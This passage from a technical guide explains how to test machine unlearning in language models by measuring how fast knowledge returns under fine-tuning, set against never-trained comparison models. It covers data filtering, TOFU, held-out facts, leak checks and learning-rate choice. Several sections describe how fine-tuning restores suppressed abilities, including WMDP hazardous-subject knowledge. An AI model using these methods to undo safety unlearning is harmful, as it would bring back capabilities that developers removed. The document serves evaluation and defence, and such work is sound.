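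For abilities, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* defines the comparison model as one trained on the original data with all content "directly related" to the ability filtered out. The tester has to decide what counts as directly related. Korean and English documents are easy to tell apart, but the English web text in the arithmetic experiment presumably included some multiplication.

### Pretraining on filtered data

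For a topic, the nearest thing to a never-trained model is a model pretrained on filtered text. The tester uses a classifier to score the training text for the unwanted topic, discards text that scores above a threshold, and trains a new model on the rest. Developers also filter pretraining data as a defence, but in a relearning test the filtered model is used only to produce the comparison curve.

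Rathi and Radford show how much the result depends on the filter. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and filtered out medicine, a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while trying to keep neighbouring knowledge such as biology. One filter dropped whole documents, and another replaced individual medical tokens in otherwise ordinary documents with a placeholder. To measure how much medical knowledge was left, they calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. At the largest size, this was about a thirtieth of the full training run for the document filter and less than a seven-thousandth for the token filter. By this measure the two models differ more than two hundredfold, though both could be described as "never trained on medicine".

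Filters also make mistakes. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish, treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove, and let a known share of the Spanish stories through the filter. Even a small share noticeably improved the filtered model's Spanish. A looser threshold catches more of the target text but also removes useful text. They cite a classifier for hazardous biology that found 98% of the target documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and filtering with it removed over 8% of the developers' training data.

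The tester has to pay for a complete pretraining run and for the classifier that filters the training data, so the filtered models in these studies have at most 1.8 billion weights.

### Fine-tuning on everything but the invented facts

The TOFU benchmark (Maini et al.) adds the knowledge by fine-tuning after pretraining, which avoids both the compute needed to pretrain a second model and the uncertainty about what that model has seen. It fine-tunes one copy of a pretrained model, such as Llama-2-7B, on data about all 200 invented authors. It fine-tunes another copy, called the retain model, only on data about the authors that will not be unlearned. Because the authors are invented, they could not have appeared in the pretraining data of either copy.

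The two copies should be trained the same way. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) gives both the same learning rate, the same weight decay and five passes through the data, and repeats the procedure on three base models, the largest with 8 billion weights. Training a 7-billion-weight retain model on 3,960 retained pairs of about 60 tokens each takes roughly 5 × 10¹⁶ operations, over a million times fewer than the pretraining run in the earlier example, so a tester can easily train several with different random seeds. Several are useful because, as Maini and colleagues point out, two retain models that differ only in their seed can assign different probabilities to the same forgotten answer.

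Researchers mostly compare the retain model's outputs with the unlearned model's before any relearning. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, applies a statistical test to the two models' outputs. In a relearning test, the tester fine-tunes the retain model on the forgotten authors and uses the resulting curve as the never-trained curve.

A never-trained model scores above zero on this benchmark. Maini and colleagues score answers from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer's wording they reproduce. Before any exposure to the invented authors, Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 and a smaller model, Phi-1.5, scored 0.44. After fine-tuning on all of them, the models scored 0.98 and 0.87. A fluent answer that repeats the author's name and the terms of the question probably gets partial credit even if the model knows nothing about the author. A target of 0.4 would be useless for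 Phi-1.5, which scored higher than that before any exposure.

The retain model gets slightly less training than the original. With 32 pairs per update and five passes through the data, the original gets 625 updates from its 4,000 pairs, and the retain model gets about 563 from the 3,600 pairs left after removing 20 authors. The tester can add 62 updates on retained authors or accept the difference, but should report which they chose.

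The more serious weakness is that the knowledge is artificial. The model learned each fact from one question and answer, in a few hundred updates at the end of its training. Facts about a real person may appear in many wordings across trillions of tokens, with much more training afterward. A method that cleanly removes facts about the invented authors may fail on a real person, and comparison with the retain model can't show this.

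### Stand-ins when retraining is impossible

Someone testing an unlearned version of a large published model usually can't retrain it and may not have its training data. They can instead train two smaller replicas, one with the topic in its training data and one without, and apply the unlearning method to the first. They then assume that the ratio of the two replicas' relearning speeds carries over to the large model.

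A result measured on small models may not hold for larger ones. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) pretrained models of four sizes on text with the medical documents filtered out, and regularly took a training step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it matched an unfiltered model of the same size, and divided the number of tokens this took by the number needed by a model trained only with filtering. The ratio was 3 at 113 million weights, 4 at 224 million, 14 at 521 million and 20 at about 1 billion, although they weakened the suppression somewhat at the largest size.

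The ratio changes less with size for other methods. Glarou and Jaggi also tested RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which fine-tunes a finished model so that its activations on forget-set text point in a random direction and its activations on other text stay the same. The ratio for RMU stayed between 1.3 and 1.5 at all four sizes. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once, so some of the variation may be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the rise from 3 to 20.

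Small replicas also do too poorly on realistic exams for the scores to be useful. Rathi and Radford found that only their 1.8-billion-parameter models answered medical questions well enough for a filter to make a measurable difference. Testers of smaller models therefore have to define the target as a loss on held-out text, which measures less directly what someone could do with the model.

The other substitute uses only the unlearned model. The tester writes new facts that the model was never trained on, in the same format as the forgotten ones, then fine-tunes one copy of the model on the forgotten facts and another on the new ones. If the first copy learns much faster than the second, some of the forgotten knowledge probably remained. Both copies start with the same architecture and general ability, and if unlearning has damaged the model so that it learns everything slowly, the damage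 slows both runs.

Using new facts for comparison works well for invented authors, because GPT-4 can produce twenty more from the same template. For a real person or subject, the tester has to find new facts as obscure and as hard to guess as the forgotten ones, and has no good way to check that they match. If the new facts are too easy to guess, as they were in the first draft of TOFU, the model will learn them too fast and the forgotten facts will seem more thoroughly removed than they are.

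### Removing biology from Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues, for example, trained models with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own classification service scores articles on 64 topics, and they assigned each article to its top-scoring topic. They used the biology articles, which contained 3.7% of the tokens, as the forget set.

The comparison used two never-trained models, each trained on a filtered version of Wikipedia. The weak filter removed only the biology articles. The strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, which were likely to contain more biology. Both models trained for as many steps as an unfiltered model, with other Wikipedia text replacing the removed articles.

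They compared these with two ways of removing the knowledge. One was RMU, which they applied to the finished unfiltered model for 250 steps. The other was their own method, selective gradient masking, which works during pretraining. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Articles labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other text, they switched the reserved parts off so that the model learned to work without them. The remaining text trained the whole network as usual. After pretraining, they set the reserved weights to zero.

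Then they fine-tuned all the weights of each model on a half-and-half mixture of biology and other text, with about 260,000 biology tokens per step. They counted the steps until the loss on held-out biology articles fell to the unfiltered model's level:

| Model | Steps to target | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
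| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

The biology articles total about 137 million tokens. The weakly filtered model had to process the equivalent of more than 60% of that before it caught up, which looks like learning the subject almost from the beginning. The RMU model needed less than 10%. Its relearning ratio is 0.15 against the weak filter and 0.14 against the strict one, so it fails with either filter.

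The result for gradient masking is less clear. Its ratio is 1.08 against the weak filter, which would mean it relearned slightly more slowly than a never-trained model, and exactly 1 against the strict filter. But all four step counts are multiples of 25. If the researchers scored the models every 25 steps, 325 and 350 are only one interval apart, which is too close to distinguish the two filters from each other or from gradient masking.

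### Two controls on the comparison

Shilov and colleagues worried that the loss might exaggerate how much biology knowledge had been removed. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Deleting part of a network may make the model give a few words extremely low probabilities in every context. The loss is 13.8 at a probability of one in a million and 6.9 at one in a thousand, so raising a word's probability from the first to the second halves its loss, even if the model is no better at predicting when the word will appear.

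To remove this effect, the researchers trained a *logit bias* for each model. This is one number for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which they added to the model's raw score for that token before it became a probability. They chose the numbers to minimise

forget-set loss + 100 × retain-set loss

The bias can make a word more or less likely everywhere, but it can't link the word to a context, so it can't restore a fact. The weight of 100 stops the bias from improving the biology score while making everything else worse. They also calibrated the filtered models using biology text, since a model that has seldom seen a biological term may give it far too low a probability. Calibrating only the unlearned model would lower its starting loss and make the never-trained model seem to know less than it does.

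They also checked that a handful of tokens didn't account for the remaining loss. After gradient masking, the loss was moderately higher across many biology tokens, which is what a broad lack of knowledge would produce.

The models also differed in general ability, which was a concern because a weaker model might relearn slowly for that reason alone. The two filtered models did better on general topics than the unfiltered one because other text had replaced the biology in their training data. The improvement was about what 10% more training computation would have given for the weak filter, and 15% for the strict one. The gradient-masked model did worse than the unfiltered one, by the equivalent of about 5% less computation.

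To roughly match the finished gradient-masked model's performance on general text, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning from earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, at step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step 8,000 for the strict one. The gradient-masked model then needed about as many fine-tuning steps as the weakly filtered one. Its biology loss fell faster at first, which the researchers take as a sign that some of the biology had been only superficially removed. It still led the strictly filtered model, but only for about the first 100 steps, compared with 150 in the unmatched runs.

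The small advantage over the weak filter therefore disappeared once general ability was about equal. RMU's failure is much too large for differences in general ability to explain.

Models matched on general text can still differ on subjects related to biology. On medicine, chemistry and environment articles, the finished strictly filtered model did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a third of the computation. The share was 62% for the gradient-masked model and 93% for the weakly filtered one. A model that knows little chemistry may well be slower to learn biology, so part of the strictly filtered model's 350 steps may be due to missing chemistry. The weakly filtered model is therefore the closer comparison for judging whether biology *articles* have been forgotten. The strictly filtered model suits someone who wants an unlearned model to lack the subject as a whole and accepts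 losing some knowledge of related subjects.

### How the filter changes the verdict

In the Wikipedia study, the two filters gave nearly the same step counts because both removed whole articles. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents makes a much larger difference. In the table below, Rathi and Radford's models have 1.8 billion weights and Glarou and Jaggi's have about 1 billion. The ratios compare the number of fine-tuning tokens needed to reach the target, which is again the loss of an unfiltered model.

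| Study | Model under test | Never-trained model | Relearning ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | RMU | Documents removed | 0.67 |
| Rathi and Radford | RMU | Tokens visible but not learned from | 0.33 |
| Rathi and Radford | RMU | Tokens replaced | 0.08 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | RMU on a filtered model | Documents removed | 1.47 |
| Glarou and Jaggi | RMU on a filtered model | Tokens replaced | 0.68 |

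Rathi and Radford's three rows describe the same unlearned model. It relearned medicine in two-thirds as many tokens as the document-filtered model needed, which could leniently be called a partial success, but in only about a thirteenth as many as the token-filtered model needed, which is a clear failure.

Glarou and Jaggi's rows have values both above and below 1. They applied RMU to a model that had already trained on filtered documents, and, as expected, it relearned more slowly than the same model without RMU. The RMU model relearned faster than the token-filtered model, except at the smallest size, where it needed slightly more tokens.

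The token filter may not be the right reference, because although it removes more of what teaches the subject, it also leaves gaps in ordinary sentences and lowers general performance more. When the forget set is a topic, the tester should build two never-trained models, one with a narrow filter and one with a broad filter, and report the ratio against each. If both ratios are far below 1, as they are for RMU on Wikipedia, the conclusion doesn't depend on where the tester draws the topic's boundary. If one ratio is above 1 and the other is below, the result depends on how the tester defines the topic.

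### What has to be equal

Any never-trained model the tester chooses must match the unlearned model in four respects before a difference in relearning speed can count as evidence of residual knowledge.

- Architecture. The two models need the same number of weights, the same layers and vocabulary, and the same training schedule. The growth of Glarou and Jaggi's ratio from 3 to 20 shows what a difference in size alone might do.
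- General performance. The tester should compare losses on unrelated text and, separately, on neighbouring subjects. An earlier checkpoint is one way to close a gap. Glarou and Jaggi adjusted the filter instead, and removed 15% of tokens because at that rate their smallest token-filtered model did as well on general text as the model with suppression.
- Starting score. Both models should begin at about the same score on the forgotten knowledge, after calibration if the score is a loss. When they can't, the report should give both starting scores, and nobody should treat a worse start as a sign of deeper forgetting. Rathi and Radford's RMU model began with a much higher medical loss than the filtered models and still caught up sooner. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* has the strictest version of this control. The researchers trained the original model to copy the outputs of the never-trained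 one until the two were nearly indistinguishable on both the forget set and the retain set. In the relearning runs, the copy still recovered Korean and multiplication much faster, at every learning rate they tried. A copy that started from random weights relearned at about the same speed as the never-trained model, so the difference must have come from the original model's weights.
- Tuning effort. The tester should search equally hard for good fine-tuning settings for each model. Rathi and Radford, and Glarou and Jaggi, give each model the learning rate that brings it to the target soonest. If the tester tuned the rate on the unlearned model alone, the never-trained model might relearn slowly only because the rate didn't suit it, and the ratio would come out too low.

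## Choosing the fine-tuning data and the test questions

Once the tester has a comparison model, both models need fine-tuning data and test questions. If the fine-tuning data contain the answers, the tester can't tell from a rising score alone how much of the gain is recovered knowledge and how much is new learning.

Accuracy after relearning can reflect new learning as well as recovered knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026), Xu, Yue and colleagues made Yi-6B, a language model with 6 billion weights, forget a collection of research abstracts and computer code, then fine-tuned it on the same collection. Its accuracy on the collection was 78.9% originally, 77.6% after unlearning and 83.8% after relearning. A model can't recover more than it lost, so roughly the last five points must come from new learning. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning may reorganise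 a model's internal representations in a useful way. A simpler explanation is that the model had extra training on the text used to test it.

### Four kinds of fine-tuning data

A tester can fine-tune on the whole forget set, part of it, retain data or unrelated data. In the running example, the model has to forget Al-Kuwaiti and one other invented author.

| Fine-tuning data | In the example | Contains the answers? | What the test can show |
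|---|---|---|---|
| The whole forget set | All 40 pairs about the two authors | Yes | Whether the unlearned model relearns faster than a never-trained one |
| Part of the forget set | The other author's 20 pairs, with questions about Al-Kuwaiti | Not if the facts are independent | Whether particular facts are still in the weights |
| Retain data only | Pairs about the other 198 authors | No | Whether more training on permitted material brings the facts back |
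| Unrelated data | Recipes, for instance | No | Whether harmless fine-tuning by a customer undoes the unlearning |

Fine-tuning on the forget set is the most direct test, because it trains the same associations that the unlearning method targeted. The test is informative only if the model's relearning speed is compared with the learning speed of a model never trained on the forget set.

With the other three kinds of data, the model can't simply learn the answers from the fine-tuning text, but its score can still rise for reasons other than residual knowledge. It may have learned the test format or become better at guessing, and a never-trained model with the same fine-tuning controls for both. That comparison doesn't control for repair, though. An unlearning method that damages the whole model lowers its score on everything, and almost any sensible fine-tuning will undo some of that damage.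 The tester should therefore also score the unlearned model on retained material. If that score rises along with the score on the unlearned material, much of the recovery may be repair.

### Holding some of the facts back

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed the most careful version of the test that uses part of the forget set. They begin with a definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose it dated from 1949 instead, and someone trained a model in that world and then made it forget the year. If unlearning really removes the fact, nothing in the final weights should help anyone work out which of the two worlds the model came from. With θ for the trained weights, U for the unlearning method and Y for the correct answer:

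I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If the two years are equally likely, it is at most one bit. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from other knowledge.

Nobody can calculate this for a large language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They make a model forget a list of independent facts and randomly split the list into a training part, T, and a test part, V. They then fine-tune the unlearned model on T and test it on V. If unlearning only blocked access to the facts, training on T may also restore access to V, since the same procedure blocked both. If unlearning removed the facts, training on T shouldn't improve the model's results on V, because the facts in V can't be inferred from those in T.

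A high score on V shows that information remained. A low score is weaker evidence, because a different method of recovery might have worked. The quantity they would ideally measure is therefore

recovered accuracy = the highest accuracy on V that any attack using the weights and T can reach

Fine-tuning on T is the one attack that they study in detail.

They tested Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights, on three lists of things that it had learned in pretraining. One was the years of major events in the 20th century. Another came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, and the last from WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. Each list had 628 questions in T and 157 in V. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient difference (which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set) and training on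 plain statements of every wrong answer to each question. The main results use versions that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on retained material. Deeb and Roger then calculated

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy on V of the original model

where both models have had the same fine-tuning on T. The rate was above 88% for every method on all three lists.

In the MMLU experiment, the model had unlearned five groups of subjects. The questions in T came from four of these groups and those in V from the fifth. Fine-tuning on T therefore reversed the unlearning directly for four groups, and the effect spread to the fifth. The result doesn't show that fine-tuning on data from outside the forget set would do the same.

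Deeb and Roger also checked that their test could find knowledge they knew was there. They invented names with random birth years and taught them to the model while changing only the first half of its layers. They then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the rest, so the birth years had to survive in the first half. Accuracy on the forgotten people fell to 35%, while accuracy on other invented people stayed at 82%. Fine-tuning on T brought accuracy on the forgotten birth years back to 83%. The test could still miss knowledge if unlearning had hidden each fact in a different part of the network, because restoring access to one fact would not restore access to the others.

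### Why held-out facts still need a never-trained model

The recovery rate compares the unlearned model with the original, so even a model that only guesses gets a rate well above zero. In an invented example, suppose that after the same fine-tuning the original model scores 80% on V and the unlearned model scores 70%. The recovery rate is 0.875, which looks terrible for the unlearning method. But if a never-trained model scores 30%, its own recovery rate is 0.375, and if it scores 60%, its rate is 0.75. A better measure takes the never-trained score as zero:

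excess recovery = (unlearned − never-trained) ÷ (original − never-trained)

This gives 0.8 when the never-trained model scores 30% and 0.5 when it scores 60%.

Real facts are often easier to guess than they look. One question on Deeb and Roger's list is when Juan Carlos I became King of Spain, with 1971, 1973, 1975 and 1978 as options. Even if nothing else on the list reveals the answer, a model that knows Franco died in 1975 and that Juan Carlos succeeded him can work it out. Some of the recovered accuracy on the list of events may therefore come from permitted knowledge. The share is unknown because nobody has a copy of Llama 3 trained without text about the 20th century.

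The invented birthdays allow a proper comparison. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model that had never seen the birthdays on T, its best accuracy on V was 31.2%. This is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and picking the best of many runs would raise it a little. In the ordinary version of the birthday experiment, where they didn't restrict training to half the layers, the recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. Since the original model can't score above 100%, the unlearned models' accuracy was also below 35%, about the same as the never-trained model's. So these two methods passed on the birthdays but failed on facts from pretraining, while RMU failed on both.

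This supports the earlier worry that a method can remove invented facts but fail to remove real ones. Deeb and Roger suspect that a model stores facts more superficially when it learns them in a short period of fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning on retain data alone

Siddiqui and colleagues fine-tuned on data that contained few or none of the forgotten examples, and they could compare every result with a model never trained on those examples. They made a small classifier forget 500 of the 5,000 airplanes in CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. They chose either the most typical airplanes, the least typical or a random selection, using published scores that rank pictures by how typical they are of their class.

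After unlearning, they fine-tuned each classifier on the whole retain set plus 0, 10 or 100 of the forgotten pictures. They then tested every classifier on the same set of forgotten pictures, which they had kept out of the fine-tuning.

The jump from about 50% to nearly 100% with no forgotten pictures, mentioned earlier, came on the atypical airplanes. The never-trained classifier stayed just below 50% on the retain set alone, since it had already trained on all of those pictures, and gained only slightly from 10 or 100 forgotten airplanes. Three of the unlearned classifiers made the jump after quite different unlearning methods:

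- SCRUB, which trains the model to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set;
- random relabelling, which trains the model on wrong labels for the forgotten pictures;
- circuit breakers, which change the network's internal representations of the forgotten pictures.

The experiment gave a cleaner result when the 500 atypical pictures came from all ten classes. The never-trained classifier's accuracy then stayed very low even with 100 forgotten pictures in the fine-tuning data, since learning some atypical pictures doesn't help a classifier recognize others. Many of the unlearned classifiers still reached nearly 100% accuracy.

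The gap disappeared on typical airplanes because the never-trained classifier already recognised them almost perfectly. A random selection gave nearly the same result, because most pictures are typical. Tests of language models should therefore use questions that a never-trained model gets wrong. But dropping every question that one never-trained model answers correctly makes that model's starting score too low, because some of its correct answers were lucky. It is better to choose the questions with one never-trained model and run the test with another, trained from a different random seed.

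Siddiqui and colleagues repeated the experiment with larger pictures from the Imagenette dataset. The table gives accuracy on atypical forgotten pictures, in percent. Weight distortion adds random noise to every weight and then trains on the retain set. Weight-distance regularisation trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from the original model's.

| Model | Before relearning | Retain set only | Retain set plus 10 forgotten pictures |
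|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained | 67.5 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| SCRUB | 85.7 | 93.4 | 94.2 |
| Weight distortion | 74.0 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| Weight-distance regularisation | 84.4 | 73.9 | 75.8 |

SCRUB had left much of the knowledge accessible before relearning began, so its final score of 93.4% overstates how much the retain set restored. The classifier unlearned with weight-distance regularisation lost more than ten points during fine-tuning. Training on retain data can cause further forgetting instead of restoring forgotten examples, so a test with retain data alone may miss knowledge that the forget set would reveal.

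The choice of retain data also matters. When Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain set with pictures that the SCRUB classifier had never seen, it recovered somewhat less. The difference was clearest when the fine-tuning data included few or no forgotten pictures, and it shrank as they added more. The original training data therefore seem to prompt recovery in a way that similar new data don't. For a language model, the tester should sample the retain data from the training text where possible.

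All of these results come from single runs. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that the gaps are too large for repeated runs to change the conclusions. That argument is persuasive for a rise from 50% to nearly 100%, but less so for a difference of two or three points between methods.

### The amount of data and its source

Xu and colleagues varied the amount and source of the relearning data together. They used gradient ascent, which trains a model to increase its error on the forget set, to put Yi-6B through 100 unlearning requests in a row. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.9% to zero. They then fine-tuned the model on text from the forget set, the retain set or an unrelated source, in amounts from 10% to 100% of the forget set's size:

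| Amount of fine-tuning data | Forget set | Retain set | Unrelated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 30% | 75.8 | 11.2 | 6.5 |
| 60% | 77.1 | 45.2 | 38.8 |
| 100% | 79.2 | 75.9 | 65.7 |

In the first row, a tenth of the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy, while the same amount of retain data restored none. In the last row, the retain set restored almost as much as the forget set. A tester who tried only small amounts would conclude that retain data and unrelated data don't restore accuracy, but enough of either restored much of it.

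The number of updates may change down the table along with the amount of data, because with one pass through each set, ten times as much data means ten times as many updates. Giving every run the same number of updates, repeating the smaller sets as needed, would separate the two effects.

The table also lacks a never-trained model, and its scores are hard to interpret because relearning started from a model that gradient ascent had wrecked. In a nearly identical run, accuracy on the retain set also fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the model could no longer solve any of the school maths problems in a standard test. So when unrelated data brought the forget score back to 65.7%, the model was probably regaining its general ability to predict text. The table doesn't show how much of the rest was specific knowledge of the forgotten abstracts and code.

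Xu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on unrelated data after gentler unlearning with a different method, on two other models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B. This restored much less of the lost performance. On the forget set, Qwen3-8B regained 4.7 of the 29.8 points it had lost, and Llama-3-8B regained 7.2 of 33.8. On the retain set, Qwen3-8B regained 2.7 of 6.5 points, and Llama-3-8B regained 2.8 of 10.0. Both models recovered a larger share of their losses on the material they were meant to keep, which suggests that the fine-tuning repaired general damage more than it brought back particular facts.

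### Topic and sentence form

Fine-tuning on text close to the forgotten topic would probably restore more of the lost knowledge than fine-tuning on unrelated text. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) tests this with fine-tuning sets at three levels of relevance, none of which contain the answers. For a model made to forget the Harry Potter books, the most relevant set describes the character Harry Potter, the middle set is about wizards and magic, and the least relevant is 20 paragraphs of "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless Latin filler text. For a model made to forget 200 famous people, the middle set is about car brands.

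In their results, more relevant data restored more knowledge, but when Yoon and colleagues equalised the number of updates, the filler text restored about as much knowledge of Harry Potter as the text about the character did.

Filler text can't teach a model anything about Harry Potter, so any knowledge of it that came back must already have been in the weights. But the score in these experiments measures how much of the original model's wording reappears, so a damaged model that starts writing fluently again will score higher even if it gets the facts wrong. A stricter test would count an answer as correct only if it contains the forgotten name, date or title. Yoon and colleagues use that kind of score in their experiments on the invented authors.

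Those are the experiments in which full-name questions about *other* authors restored the forgotten names, and different questions about the *same* authors did not. Yoon and colleagues measured how alike two sentences are by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ length of the longer sentence)

"Born in Kuwait" and "born in Taipei" are both 14 characters long and differ by six character changes, so their similarity is 1 − 6/14, or about 0.57. On average, full-name questions about other authors had a similarity of 0.45 to the forgotten questions, while different questions about the same authors had 0.23. The BLUR sets for Harry Potter differed far less in similarity, with 0.19 for the most relevant set and 0.18 for both the middle set and the filler. This may help explain why the three sets worked about equally well.

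Yoon and colleagues say the effect arises because unlearning methods suppress an answer's template more than its specific content. In "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti", the template recurs in many answers, while the name occurs in only a few. During unlearning, the loss rose faster on the template than on the name. The model no longer tended to start such a sentence, but it kept much of the knowledge needed to finish it. Fine-tuning on other authors' names restored the template, and the model produced the forgotten names again.

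They then rewrote the forget set in many sentence forms before unlearning, which lowered its average similarity to the fine-tuning questions from 0.45 to 0.22. After 50 steps of gradient ascent on the rewritten set, the same fine-tuning brought back none of the names.

A tester should therefore include at least one fine-tuning set that has the same form as the test questions but covers subjects the model never had to forget. For the invented authors, this set can come from the retain data. A second set should share the topic of the test questions but not their form. If only the first set restores the answers, unlearning has probably suppressed a sentence pattern. If neither does, the evidence that the knowledge is gone is stronger than either set could give alone.

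### Statements and multiple-choice questions

A fact can appear as a plain statement ("Aidan Li was born in 1965") or as a multiple-choice question with four years to choose from. Deeb and Roger applied unlearning to plain statements, then fine-tuned and tested the model on multiple-choice questions, because a method that removes a fact should remove it in every format.

They also compared several versions of the fine-tuning data. In one, the model learned from plain statements worded differently from those used for unlearning. In the others, it saw multiple-choice questions and learned to predict the letter of the right answer, the letter and the answer, or the whole text including the question. Training on the whole text recovered the most.

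The fine-tuning data and the test questions had the same format in that version, so the result may partly reflect practice with the format. Fine-tuning on plain text and testing with multiple-choice questions can understate relearning, since a model can regain a fact and still do badly because it handles the format poorly. If the formats differ, the tester can first give every model, including the never-trained one, brief practice on multiple-choice questions about something else.

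The test format also sets the lowest score a model is likely to get. Scores on open questions with exact-match scoring start close to zero, which leaves more room to detect a difference than multiple-choice questions do. However, a model that knows the answer may be marked wrong for wording it differently.

### Matching the data to the purpose

Testers should fine-tune the model on data similar to what the attacker they are worried about would have and, where possible, use test questions that those data don't answer.

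For a deletion request, the most sensitive test is to compare how fast the unlearned model and the never-trained model learn the forget set. It is also worth fine-tuning both models on retain data alone. If the unlearned model's score on the deleted material rises in that run and the never-trained model's doesn't, the most likely reason is residual knowledge.

A company that sells fine-tuning access will mostly worry about customers who undo the unlearning by accident, so it should test with the kinds of data customers upload. The data should come in several sentence forms, including the form of the test questions. Xu and colleagues' table suggests trying large amounts of data as well as small ones.

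Testing on facts held out of the fine-tuning data is the best way to check whether a published model still contains certain facts when nobody can retrain it. The tester should use real facts from pretraining and add invented ones to show how a model that never learned the facts would score.

An adversary who wants a forbidden ability can collect a lot of related text, and some of it will answer some of the test questions. Excluding those answers from the fine-tuning data would make the test weaker than a realistic attack. The tester should therefore allow new learning, compare how many steps the unlearned model and the never-trained model each need to reach the target, and report the strongest recovery across the data sets.

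### Checking for leaks

When the design depends on keeping the answers out of the fine-tuning data, the tester has to check that they aren't there. The data should be split by fact, not by question, so that all questions involving the same fact are on the same side. With the invented authors, the safest split is by person, because an answer about one of Al-Kuwaiti's books may mention his birthplace or another title. Searching the fine-tuning data for each answer's key words will then find most direct leaks.

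Such a search can also flag harmless passages. Yoon and colleagues' questions about the same authors pair Al-Kuwaiti's name with Kuwait City, as the test question does, but in reverse order. Fine-tuning on these questions after 50 steps of unlearning restored none of the names.

A word search can't find two questions that ask for the same thing in different words. For the WMDP questions, Deeb and Roger used a model that turns similar texts into similar lists of numbers, and removed questions that were too close to one another. They also removed groups of questions that called for the same skill. They set a strict threshold and read the pairs just below it to check that they were about different facts. This left only 785 of 3,260 questions, and most of those removed were not really duplicates. When there are plenty of questions, it is reasonable to lose good ones in order to remove the leaks.

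Fine-tuning data can also leak answers that a model has to infer. If the data mention that Anna is Ben's mother and that Clara is Ben's full sister, a model can work out who Clara's mother is without any residual knowledge. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) studies this problem using invented family relationships and biographies. The unlearning methods it tests could not remove even one fact so thoroughly that the model couldn't deduce it from others without also harming the model's general usefulness. Family ties, dates that fix other dates, and places that imply nationalities all need checking by hand.

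The most reliable check is to run the planned fine-tuning on a model that has seen neither part of the split. If its score on the held-out questions rises well above its starting level, either the fine-tuning data leak answers to those questions or the model is learning to guess. The tester should find out which before testing the unlearned model.

Even invented data need this care. In an early version of Deeb and Roger's birthday experiment, a few of the random names appeared more than once with different birth years, and fine-tuning on T recovered the forgotten birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicate names, the researchers replaced them with unique ones. Fine-tuning then failed to recover most of the birthdays that had been unlearned with gradient difference or by training on wrong answers, which reversed the conclusion about both methods.

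## Setting the learning rate, optimiser and budget

The tester must choose the size of the weight updates, the optimiser, whether to train all the weights or only a few, and when to stop. Updates that are too small hardly change the model, and updates that are too large wreck it, so its score stays low in both cases. A model that still contains the facts it was meant to forget then looks as if it had lost them, so a low score from one setting is weak evidence that the facts are gone.

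### Too small and too large

The learning rate, η, is the number that multiplies each update. In plain gradient descent, each step subtracts η times the gradient from the weights. The two-direction valley used earlier to explain Tran's bound shows what happens at the extremes. Its loss has a curvature λ of 100 in the steep direction and 1 in the shallow one. Each step multiplies the distance to the lowest point in a direction by 1 − ηλ, so after t steps

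remaining distance = (1 − ηλ)^t × starting distance

Suppose the forgotten knowledge returns only when the weights move along the shallow direction. With η = 0.0001, 100 steps cover 1% of the distance, and the tester sees no recovery. With η = 0.03, 100 steps would cover 95%, but the factor in the steep direction is 1 − 3 = −2, so the error there doubles in size at every step and training diverges. Only rates below 2/100 = 0.02 are stable, and only rates near that limit make much progress in 100 steps.

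Nobody knows the curvatures of a real language model's loss in advance, and unlearning can change them, so a learning rate that suited the original model may be too large for the unlearned one.

### The same model at 0.123 and 0.755

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) report in unusual detail how much the settings matter. They trained Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion weights on the TOFU authors, then used several unlearning methods to make copies forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the data. For each case they also trained a reference model on only the retain set.

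They score forgetting with a measure called extraction strength. The tester gives the model a question and the first k tokens of the correct answer, and finds the smallest k for which the model completes the rest word for word. For an answer of |y| tokens,

extraction strength = 1 − k/|y|

If the answer has 20 tokens, the extraction strength is 0.25 when the model needs the first 15 to complete it and 0.9 when it needs only the first 2. A model that was never trained on the answer still scores a little above zero, because the last word or two often follow from the rest.

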